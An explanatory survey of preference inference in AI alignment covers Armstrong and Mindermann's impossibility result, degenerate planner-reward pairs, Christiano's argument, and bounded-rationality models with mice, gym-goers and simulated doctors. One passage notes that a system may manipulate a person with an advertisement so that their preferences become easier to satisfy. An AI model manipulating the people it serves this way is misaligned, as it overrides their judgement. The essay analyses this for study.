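The bound applies even to the most cautious assistant, and other assistants can do much worse. An assistant that concludes the agent likes A and picks A every time risks losing the full 10. Choosing A five times and C five times limits the loss to 5 if only those two reward functions are possible. But if the agent may want only A, only B or only C, with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others, the assistant can do no better than choose among the three at random with equal probabilities, which loses 6.7 on average.

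*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound even when only some reward functions are possible, as long as those are varied enough. For example, if the agent wants to be in one of two places and the assistant doesn't know which, the assistant can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

These are worst-case results that depend on treating every planner as possible, which is why Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem unsurprising. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that the regret result was not really new, and advised them to emphasise their findings about simplicity. In practice, few people would take a perverse planner seriously. When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones, and the perverse planner seems needlessly complicated.

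### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because each fits the behaviour without explaining it. For the agent that always takes A, the pairs are as follows.

| Planner | Rewards for A, B, C | Why the agent takes A | Best choice on its behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "always A" whatever the rewards | 0, 0, 0 | It would do so anyway | Any |
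| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 0 | A has the highest reward | A |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, 0 | A has the lowest reward | B or C |

The same construction works for complicated behaviour. For a mouse in a maze, the greedy pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the mouse does at each junction and 0 to everything else. If the mouse turns left at the third junction and then scratches its ear, this pair implies that it wanted to do both. The mouse never makes a mistake under the greedy pair, but it makes the worst possible choice at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

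### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A list of a million As has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list is likely to reproduce it. A simplicity prior gives an explanation less probability the longer its shortest program is. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the probability.

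The shortest program for a degenerate pair can't be much longer than the shortest program for any other compatible pair, including the true one. Suppose the true pair takes 10,000 bits to describe. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy. A few more instructions can wrap that policy in a planner that ignores rewards, and pair the planner with a reward function of zero. If these instructions take 20 bits, the indifferent pair needs at most 10,020 bits. Similar instructions produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy, to within a constant (Proposition 7).

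Proposition 8 deals with negation. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so that

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Every compatible pair therefore has a compatible opposite, and describing the opposite takes only two extra minus signs. Suppose a sensible explanation of a mouse's behaviour is that it wants cheese, plans well and trusts an outdated memory of where the cheese is. The opposite explanation is that it hates cheese, plans well to get what it hates and trusts the same outdated memory. The two explanations are about equally complex and predict the same behaviour.

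Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as negating a planner or wrapping a policy take at most $c$ extra bits. Ordinary languages plausibly meet this condition with a small $c$. But someone could design a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair takes a billion characters. Switching between two languages changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

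The size of $c$ matters because, if each bit halves the probability, 20 extra bits make an explanation about a million times less likely. Two pairs of "comparable complexity" may therefore have very different probabilities. A reviewer of the submitted version worried that the constants might be large and asked for upper limits on them. A small difference could also favour the wrong pair. Negating a pair twice gives back the original, so a language may have a shorter program for the mouse that hates cheese than for the mouse that loves it. The prior would then strongly favour one of them because of the choice of language rather than anything about mice.

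Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Excluding pairs that are slow to run need not exclude the greedy pair. Its reward function has to work out what the policy would do for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann propose a planner that reads the reward function's program, recognises the instruction "do what the policy does" and runs the policy once. (This requires a planner that can read programs, not just rewards.) The indifferent pair is already about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would leave the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, while limiting only the planner's complexity would leave the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. If we required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we could still meet that requirement by dividing the maze in two and using the indifferent pair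 in one half and the greedy pair in the other.

### Is the sensible explanation the simplest?

The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but a simplicity prior could still select the sensible pair if it were even simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't. By a sensible pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They can't define this formally, since doing so would come close to solving the whole problem, so their arguments for the conjecture are informal.

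One argument is that a sensible pair, unlike the degenerate pairs, contains a lot of detail about errors. In an anchoring experiment by Ariely and colleagues, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to give the strength of this bias for each person in each situation, and separately for chocolate and wine, since the strength seems to differ between them.

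People also disagree about which choices are errors. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Some thought it was rational to follow the rule, others did not, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Other researchers found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Choosing a sensible pair therefore requires information about the person judging the behaviour as well as about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

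*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their entire policy, so the policy isn't enough to deduce them. For example, the policy "always A" doesn't include how much the agent loses by taking A, but any full account of its preferences and biases does.

This argument has a gap, because an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour without needing a longer program. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour stores a set of preferences and plans imperfectly to satisfy them. Someone who reads that program gets the preferences and biases without needing any extra code. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex than the sensible pair, because they would have to contain the sensible pair to work out the policy. Propositions 7 and 8 are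 compatible with this possibility. The main evidence against it is that nobody has yet found a way to get the sensible pair from the policy, as somebody might have if it were so easy. This evidence is weak, because nobody has a complete human policy to try it on.

The reasoning behind the conjecture also seems to count against preferring simple laws in physics, which works well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and we can invent degenerate explanations there too, such as an empty universe governed by the law that everything that happens, happens. But physicists can test a law by its predictions, including predictions about experiments nobody has tried, whereas a planner-reward pair makes no prediction about the agent that the full policy doesn't already make. People need the pair to judge what the agent should have done, and no observation of the agent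 directly tests that judgement.

A short program for human behaviour that contains a recognisable set of preferences would refute the conjecture.

### Why better predictions don't solve the problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract from this table even a roughly reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open and would be hard even for a simple imaginary person in a toy world.

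Christiano's argument starts from the purpose of inferring a goal, which is to do better than the expert. A machine with a perfectly accurate model of an expert can only imitate the expert, errors included. To do better, it needs a model of the expert's errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Machine-learning methods usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this can't improve the division between good and bad decisions once the predictions are already perfect.

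Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave fairly rationally and a little noise explains most of their departures from rationality. He doubts that such models would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have many kinds of consequences. He argues that people aren't rational agents with some noise added, and that describing exactly how they depart from rationality may be no easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also thinks progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what a person really wants is not well defined.

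Christiano's argument doesn't depend on programming languages or program length, so it avoids the technical objections to Armstrong and Mindermann. But it doesn't prove that the problem is impossible. A good theory of human error might still exist, though Christiano claims that the usual ways of training and testing models won't find it.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For instance, an observer may assume that forgetting one's keys is a mistake and that few people want to be locked out.

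Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, denies that the impossibility result is a form of radical scepticism, and describes how a few normative assumptions might be enough. A programmer labels some examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people often overlook options they have never seen", from which a learning algorithm forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias. The algorithm can then use psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain far more information about human motives than any programmer could label.

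In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the categories are too hard to separate for this to work. He argues that anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste, since paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number resembles paying more for it because it comes in a nicer box. Racial bias and hindsight bias look quite different from anchoring and from each other. An algorithm that learns from a few labelled cases might sort similar cases correctly but make large errors elsewhere. Making the algorithm more intelligent would not solve this, just as it cannot make up for missing labels in image classification. Nobody knows yet which scenario is closer to the truth, and the impossibility result is consistent with both.

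Normative assumptions also affect what an assistant may do to the person it serves. Suppose a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and the person buys the product. The person may be rational and now want the product, or their preferences may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that both explanations fit the purchase. They also show that a system that assigns the first explanation a low probability may still manipulate the person, if the new preference is much easier to satisfy and satisfying it barely interferes with satisfying the old one.

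### Evidence beyond choices

Asking the agent what it wants does not by itself reveal its goals, because an answer is also behaviour, and the planner-reward pairs that fit the agent's choices can fit its answers too. Armstrong gives the example of a dishonest politician, whose speeches are better evidence of what the audience likes to hear than of what the politician believes. To treat a statement as a true report of the agent's goals, the observer has to assume that the agent is sincere and knows what it wants, at least on this subject.

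Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A smoker may light a cigarette and disapprove of doing so. If the same preferences lie behind both responses, the difference must come from bias. People also tend to discount the future more heavily when they act than when they say what they prefer. This comparison can reduce the number of labels an observer needs, but it assumes that preferences stay the same while biases vary. The observer also needs some reason to think approval is less biased than action, because the smoker's disapproval could be the mistake.

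The agent's internal decision process is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls (matches his bet) instead of folding. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. These reward functions are exact opposites in this situation but lead to the same action. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%.

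This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent. A variable called "chance of winning" in computer code might hold something else, and neurons have no labels. *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access* therefore distinguishes between an agent's behaviour, its algorithm, and its algorithm with the parts correctly labelled. It argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from behaviour but a poor guide for choosing the labels. One very simple labelling calls nearly all of the agent an "action selector" and leaves almost nothing for beliefs and preferences, which is roughly the indifferent planner again. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, can exclude labels like these. A commenter on the post asks whether preferences need to be a part of the algorithm, or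 whether observers calculate them from many parts that have other functions.

Philosophers call the problem of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch *radical interpretation*. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Donald Davidson tried to solve it from facts about behaviour and David Lewis from all the physical facts about a person, while researchers who study the inside of AI systems now start from facts about computation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is sceptical of both behavioural and internal evidence, arguing that measures of how strongly a system pursues goals only show how well some formal model fits it. That may be too pessimistic for cases like Alice's, where the two candidate procedures use the cards differently. But the observer still needs to interpret the procedure before it can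 count as evidence about her goal.

Knowing how an agent came to exist can help exclude strange goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about most animals' motives, which makes their beliefs easier to infer. With language models, both goals and beliefs are often uncertain. Even for living things, an agent's origin is only a rough guide to its goals. Christiano suggests that the most principled account of what the human brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same objection to the proposal that human biases are efficient shortcuts for the environments in which people evolved.

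### Restrictions on the planner

Most practical methods avoid the impossibility result by restricting the set of planners. The set must be narrow enough to exclude perverse explanations but broad enough to cover the agent's real mistakes. Assuming that the agent is rational excludes the anti-greedy pair. To exclude the greedy pair, the observer must also restrict the reward functions, perhaps to those that depend on cheese and cats and not on which way the mouse turns at the third junction.

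Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that the agent plans a little way ahead, acts on the plan and then plans again. It may therefore walk up to a locked gate before realising that it needs a key. An observer who uses this model can infer from the failed attempt that the agent wants to get through the gate, whereas an observer who assumes perfect planning has trouble explaining the wasted walk. The improvement depends on the agent planning in roughly this way.

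*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) combines a restricted planner with labelled examples. Its agents follow nearly the shortest path to their goals, with some noise, and the training data come from a simulator that records each agent's desires, beliefs and goals. The trained model infers these from movements alone, but the paper explicitly does not claim that behaviour alone would be enough to identify them. The researchers built the agents, so they can check the model's answers against what each agent actually wants, which they could not do with people.

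Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it in advance. Skalse and Abate describe a 2019 study in which researchers learned the planner and the reward function in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. The impossibility result doesn't apply to this approach if the data on the planner come from tasks whose rewards the observer already knows.

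A weaker restriction is to trust the agent only in some situations. For faulty reward sensors, Everitt and colleagues assume that the readings are correct in certain safe states and wrong in at most a fixed number of other states. All their positive results depend on this assumption. They also prove that, even under this assumption, some agents that reason carefully about possible faults can still suffer nearly the maximum regret. The corresponding assumption about a person might be that they choose well when the options are familiar and the result is immediate, such as when they pick a flavour of ice cream, but may choose badly when they take out a mortgage. The observer could then learn the person's tastes from their choices of ice cream, but would need further assumptions to infer from those choices what they want in a house.

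## What changes when the errors are systematic?

Systematic errors are often predictable, so an observer who expects a particular kind can build it into the planner and infer its strength together with the reward function. The unknowns are then the reward function $R$ and some error parameters $\theta$, and Bayes' rule updates both at once:

$$P(R, \theta \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R, \theta)\, P(R)\, P(\theta).$$

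Even within one family of planners, a stronger bias combined with a different reward function may produce the same behaviour, so each model needs observations that distinguish bias from reward.

### A preference that reverses

Skalse and Abate (2025) report in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that extensive behavioural research suggests people and other animals discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*. In the simplest version, a reward $r$ is worth $r/(1+\text{delay})$, so its value falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and slowly after that.

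Suppose a mouse stands at a junction. The left passage leads to a crumb worth 6, three steps away. The right passage leads to an identical crumb, also three steps away, and then to cheese worth 10, one step further on. The run ends when the mouse eats. From the junction, the mouse values the cheese at 10/5 = 2.0 and either crumb at 6/4 = 1.5, so it goes right, intending to eat the cheese. When it reaches the crumb, it values the crumb at 6 and the cheese at only 10/2 = 5, so it eats the crumb.

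Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because coming a step closer multiplies both values by the same factor. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with exponential discounting therefore has to explain the run as noise. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a mouse that values the crumb at 6 and the cheese at 10 would go right 90% of the time but then stop for the crumb only 5% of the time, so the run has a probability of about 4%. If the values were swapped, the mouse would have no reason to prefer either passage, so it would go right half the time and then almost always eat the crumb, and the run would have a probability of about 50%. A single run makes the swapped rewards about 12 times as likely as the true ones. Ten such runs make them more than 40 billion times as likely, so the observer becomes almost certain that the mouse prefers crumbs to cheese.

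An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting gets the order right but still can't determine the exact rewards. In the general form, a reward is worth $r/(1 + k \cdot \text{delay})$, where a larger $k$ means a more impatient agent. With $k = 1$, a mouse without noise behaves this way if the cheese is worth between 7.5 and 12. With $k = 0.2$ the range is 6.75 to 7.2, and with $k = 2$ it is 7.7 to 18. So a very impatient mouse that loves cheese can behave like a fairly patient mouse that only slightly prefers it. The experimenter can check that the mouse prefers cheese by removing the crumb from the right passage, then estimate $k$ by varying the distance between the crumb and the cheese.

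### Temptation and false beliefs in one model

Evans and colleagues built both hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into the planner. Their agent chooses with Boltzmann noise, and the reward it expects from an action $d$ steps ahead is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1 + kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

The agent's plans depend on how it predicts its own later choice, $a'$. A *naive* agent assumes that it will weigh rewards later as it does now, so it expects to walk past the crumb. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts that $d$ will be reset to 0 when it gets there, changing how it weighs rewards, so it can avoid the crumb. The agent also assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. These probabilities may be badly wrong at first, and the agent updates them when it observes something.

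The observer has to infer the rewards, the initial beliefs, $k$, $\beta$ and the agent's type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). Evans and colleagues start by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally likely, then divide the ranges into a grid and compute the posterior probability of every combination.

Their examples are walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but turns off on the way and eats at a doughnut shop. This is inefficient whichever she prefers, because the other doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. The model produces two explanations: her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them when they are close. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting doughnut shop,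 as a sophisticated agent would. But if the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing this. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

In a third example, an agent chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because it attributes the doughnuts to temptation and the café visit to a successful attempt to avoid it. A model that doesn't allow for time-inconsistent agents infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

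Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. 120 participants who already knew that the agent liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, who knew nothing about the agent's tastes or beliefs, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than time inconsistency, and the model's three leading explanations for each walk matched theirs. In the third example, 54% of 50 participants thought the agent preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so this doesn't establish that most people would think so, but it suggests that people don't just count choices, since counting would favour doughnuts.

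People's judgements are a questionable standard because Alice has no true preference to check them against. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, found that observers are themselves biased towards plans that are easy to predict. They showed 47 adults part of an agent's path as it collected components and asked which of four products it was trying to make. The participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.916 with a model that favoured easily predicted plans, compared with 0.765 for a model that considered every possible plan. They chose tasks on which the two models disagreed, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. But a method tuned to match human judgements would probably acquire this bias too. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard.

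In the model, different combinations of Alice's liking for the café, her impatience and the noise in her choices can explain the same behaviour, as can different combinations of Beth's liking for noodles and her beliefs. Observing Alice on a walk that passes no doughnut shop would show what she prefers when nothing tempts her, and observing her repeat the same walk would show how noisy her choices are. Telling Beth at the start that the noodle shop is closed would rule out the false belief that it is open.

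### What the right discount curve leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how an agent discounts, an observer may be unable to infer its rewards precisely enough to determine what the agent would do if it discounted consistently.

In one example, a person decides whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits one step later 30, and going home 0. If a reward $r$ is discounted to $r/(1+\text{delay})$, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is more than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than going home. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership but then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never buys the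 membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically, and no other form of discounting guarantees consistent preferences over time.

Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to all three types of agent. For naive and sophisticated agents, they show that the policy determines the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping (Theorems 6 and 7). Like ordinary shaping, the modified form shifts all action values in a state by the same amount, but the values are those the time-inconsistent agent calculates.

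Ordinary shaping preserves the policy order for an agent with consistent preferences, but the modified kind need not. Suppose the gym-goer is naive. A second reward function, with 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits, fits the person's behaviour exactly as well as the first. Under both functions, buying looks 1 better than going home at the start, and exercising looks 1 worse than going home at the gym, so even the frequency of each mistake is the same. An adviser who wants to help this person, and who discounts exponentially at 0.9, would reach different conclusions from the two functions. Exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 under the first, so the adviser should encourage it, but −1 under the second, so the adviser should let the person go home. The adviser can't tell from the record of behaviour whether the person wants to be fit and keeps lapsing, or likes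 having a membership and dislikes exercise.

Their Theorem 9 shows that this problem is general. In nearly every environment where all runs end within a fixed number of steps, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two discount functions treat the first step of delay identically. The theorem also covers agents that count all rewards within a fixed horizon equally and ignore later ones. It doesn't show that the counterpart is plausible, so an observer with good reason to think that people value fitness could reject the second reward function. To settle the matter from behaviour, the observer would need to see people choose between the benefits and something else, for instance when people who have just exercised are offered another reward of known size instead.

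Even a complete reward function wouldn't determine how to help the gym-goer. The person prefers to exercise when making the plan, but prefers to go home when the time comes. Skalse and Abate note that "better" has no unambiguous meaning for such an agent. Favouring the earlier preference is therefore a normative assumption.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

False beliefs create an ambiguity even for an agent that plans perfectly. Suppose a mouse can open a box that may contain food or take a seed worth 3, and with $\beta = 1$ it opens the box 88% of the time. The log-probability ratio implies that it expects the box to be worth 5. It may think there is a 50% chance of food worth 10, or be certain of food worth 5. Its choice depends on the probability multiplied by the reward, so more choices of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations. But if the experimenter first shows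 the mouse that the box contains food, a mouse that values the food at 10 will choose the box 99.9% of the time, while one that values it at 5 will still choose it 88% of the time.

Standard methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming the agent's beliefs are correct. In the framework that Rawat and Rust survey, people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will do, and a single transition function describes both those beliefs and the environment.

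*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models an animal that sees only part of its environment and acts optimally under possibly incorrect beliefs about how that environment works. It infers both the animal's rewards and its beliefs, including how those beliefs change as the animal forages, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually infers only the rewards and inverse optimal control only the beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the method to continuous movement. It trains agents to act optimally under many combinations of rewards and assumed dynamics, then finds the combination that best explains the observed actions. In a test on a simulated agent whose rewards and beliefs the researchers knew, the method recovered both.

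The method can recover both a belief and a reward when they affect different sets of choices. A mouse that overestimates how slippery the floor is will avoid every wet square, whereas a mouse that dislikes one particular corner will avoid only that corner. The method also depends on the animal planning optimally given its beliefs. If the animal plans badly, the method may wrongly attribute its mistakes to strange beliefs, and a test on a simulated optimal planner can't detect this error.

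### Goals behind failed plans

An agent with correct beliefs and stable preferences can still fail because it doesn't think far enough ahead. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent wants a blue gem behind several locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two more keys first, and gets stuck. Some methods for recognising plans assume that the agent can always reach its goal, so they can't infer from a failure like this that the agent wanted the blue gem. People can make such inferences easily, and even 18-month-old infants will help an adult whose plan has failed.

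Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent alternates between planning and acting. Each search for a plan may examine only a limited number of states. This *budget* is random and rarely very large. The search noisily favours states that seem to lie on short routes to the goal. If two squares have estimated total route lengths of 10 and 12 and the noise parameter is 1, the search examines the first square 7.4 times as often as the second. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state the search selected.

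Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, infers the goal while the agent is still moving:

1. Draw many guesses about the agent's goal, each with an empty plan.
2. Whenever a guess has no planned action for the current state, draw a search budget and extend its plan by a limited search towards the guessed goal.
3. When the agent moves, multiply each guess's weight by the probability of the observed position under its plan.
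4. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, make copies of those and drop the weak ones. Then try switching some guesses to goals near the agent, or replanning from the point where the predicted path left the real one.

The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that share it. Because the agent plans only a few steps at a time, the observer can do the same and doesn't have to compute a complete policy for every possible goal in advance. In the experiments, this method inferred goals from both successful and failed attempts more accurately than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and often needed orders of magnitude less computation.

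The same behaviour can be explained by a small search budget or by a different goal. An agent that unlocks one door and stops may have wanted the gem but planned badly, or may just have wanted to see behind the door. Giving it spare keys would help distinguish the two, because an agent that wants the gem would then continue. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a newer version of the model in which the agent has both a limited search and Boltzmann noise in its actions. This adds a second ambiguity, since a wrong turn may come from too little search or from a low $\beta$. The observer can separate these causes by making the route harder to find without making it longer, which should increase errors from limited search but not errors from noise.

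### Inferring how much an agent thinks

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) bases its model on this difference. In its opening example, an agent goes to a blue star when that is the only one available and to an orange star when it can see a way to either. When a more complicated maze hides the way to the orange star, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the orange star is no further away than before. A Boltzmann model can't explain this switch, because the more complicated maze doesn't change the true value of either route.

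The model gives each agent $i$ a probability distribution over budgets $b$ and averages over them:

$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, b).$$

Computing this sum would normally require running the agent's planning procedure separately for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which produce a usable answer at every stage and improve it as they run. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so the observer gets the answers for those depths without separate runs.

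Jacob and colleagues first tested the method in simulated mazes with five exits, each with its own reward, and agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its estimates of $\beta$ didn't differ noticeably between the agents. The test was easy, because the agents followed exactly the model being fitted. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, since guessing at random among four moves would be right 25% of the time. The method inferred how far the agents looked ahead better than it inferred what they wanted, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards.

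They also applied the method to human data from chess and from nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which players describe colours to a partner. It predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with measures of the players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task. The chess results support this account of human error, but they don't test whether the method can recover an unknown goal, because we already know that both players want to win.

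A more practical test, from robotics, is whether the inferred goal still works in a new scene. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot watches one to three demonstrations of a chore, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model proposes goals as short computer programs, and a planner scores each one by how rational the demonstration would be if that were the goal. The scoring allows for Boltzmann noise in both the choice of strategy and the movements. The robot's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems without this scoring after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. Many programs fit the same demonstration, so the method also needs a prior and a preference for specific explanations. Without these, "put the utensils in the pot" would fit too, with the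 order of size as a coincidence. Another demonstration with the utensils laid out differently would make that coincidence less likely.

### One formula for several biases

Most of these models add one or two errors to an otherwise rational agent. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, propose a general form called inverse bounded rational control. Their agent maximises its expected return minus three costs:

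$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] - w_1 C_{\text{action}} - w_2 C_{\text{model}} - w_3 C_{\text{belief}}.$$

The first penalty measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default, such as standard clinical guidelines. The second measures how far its model of the environment departs from unbiased knowledge, and the third measures how surprising its successive beliefs are. The weights determine how flexible, optimistic and adaptive the agent is, and they can be negative, for instance for a pessimist. If the default is to choose evenly among the actions and the other two penalties have no effect, the agent is the maximum-entropy agent of standard inverse reinforcement learning.

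Jarrett and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated doctor, who can keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. Half the patients are ill and each test is 70% accurate, so the true probability of illness is 84% after two positive results and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for three positive results. Two biased doctors tend to stop after two, one because it overestimates how much the tests show, the other because it interprets them correctly but requires less certainty.

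Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't tell the two biased doctors apart. It infers that both care less about wrong diagnoses than they actually do. The true ratio of the loss from a wrong diagnosis to the gain from a correct one is 3.6, but the estimates are 2.7 for one doctor and 2.6 for the other. Jarrett and colleagues' method separates them, using 1,000 simulated runs, but only because the researchers supply the true rewards and infer only the biases. If the rewards were also unknown, a lower penalty for mistakes could again account for the behaviour that either bias produces. Asking the doctors how likely they think illness is after each test would help, since only one of them would overestimate it.

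They then applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where clinicians decide whether to order brain scans. The inferred optimism was lower for patients who were over 75, female or carriers of a genetic risk factor, which fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. But the researchers chose the reward function themselves, with a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty. If clinicians think a scan is more worthwhile for older patients, that preference could appear as a difference in inferred optimism.

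### When a bias makes rewards easier to infer

An irrational person can reveal more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person could, if the observer models their bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows this for biases represented as changes to the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The paper explains the result using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the rewards. A bias can increase mutual information by making agents with different reward functions behave differently.

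The mouse at the junction shows how this can happen. A perfectly patient mouse eats the cheese if it is worth more than 6 and a crumb if it is worth less, so an observer learns only whether the cheese is worth more or less than 6. A naive hyperbolic mouse with $k = 1$ behaves in one of three ways. If the cheese is worth less than 7.5, the mouse has no reason to favour the right passage, so over many runs it uses both and eats crumbs. If the cheese is worth between 7.5 and 12, it always goes right and then eats the crumb. Above 12, it goes right and eats the cheese. The hyperbolic mouse therefore reveals more about its rewards, if the observer knows $k$. If the cheese is worth 10, an observer who thinks $k$ is 0.2 would see the mouse go right and eat the crumb, and conclude that the cheese is worth about 7.

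### Learning the errors from data

Listing people's biases by hand takes a lot of work, and the list may be wrong. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a list by not separating goals from errors. A language model writes short programs that could produce the observed behaviour, and Bayesian inference weights them by how well they predict each action. For someone crossing a road, the program might be "wait for the green light, then go". This approach predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than competing methods in simulated grid worlds and households, and predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. But a program can predict that someone will wait at the light without showing whether they want to avoid being hit or avoid a fine, so it gives an assistant little guidance when the lights break down.

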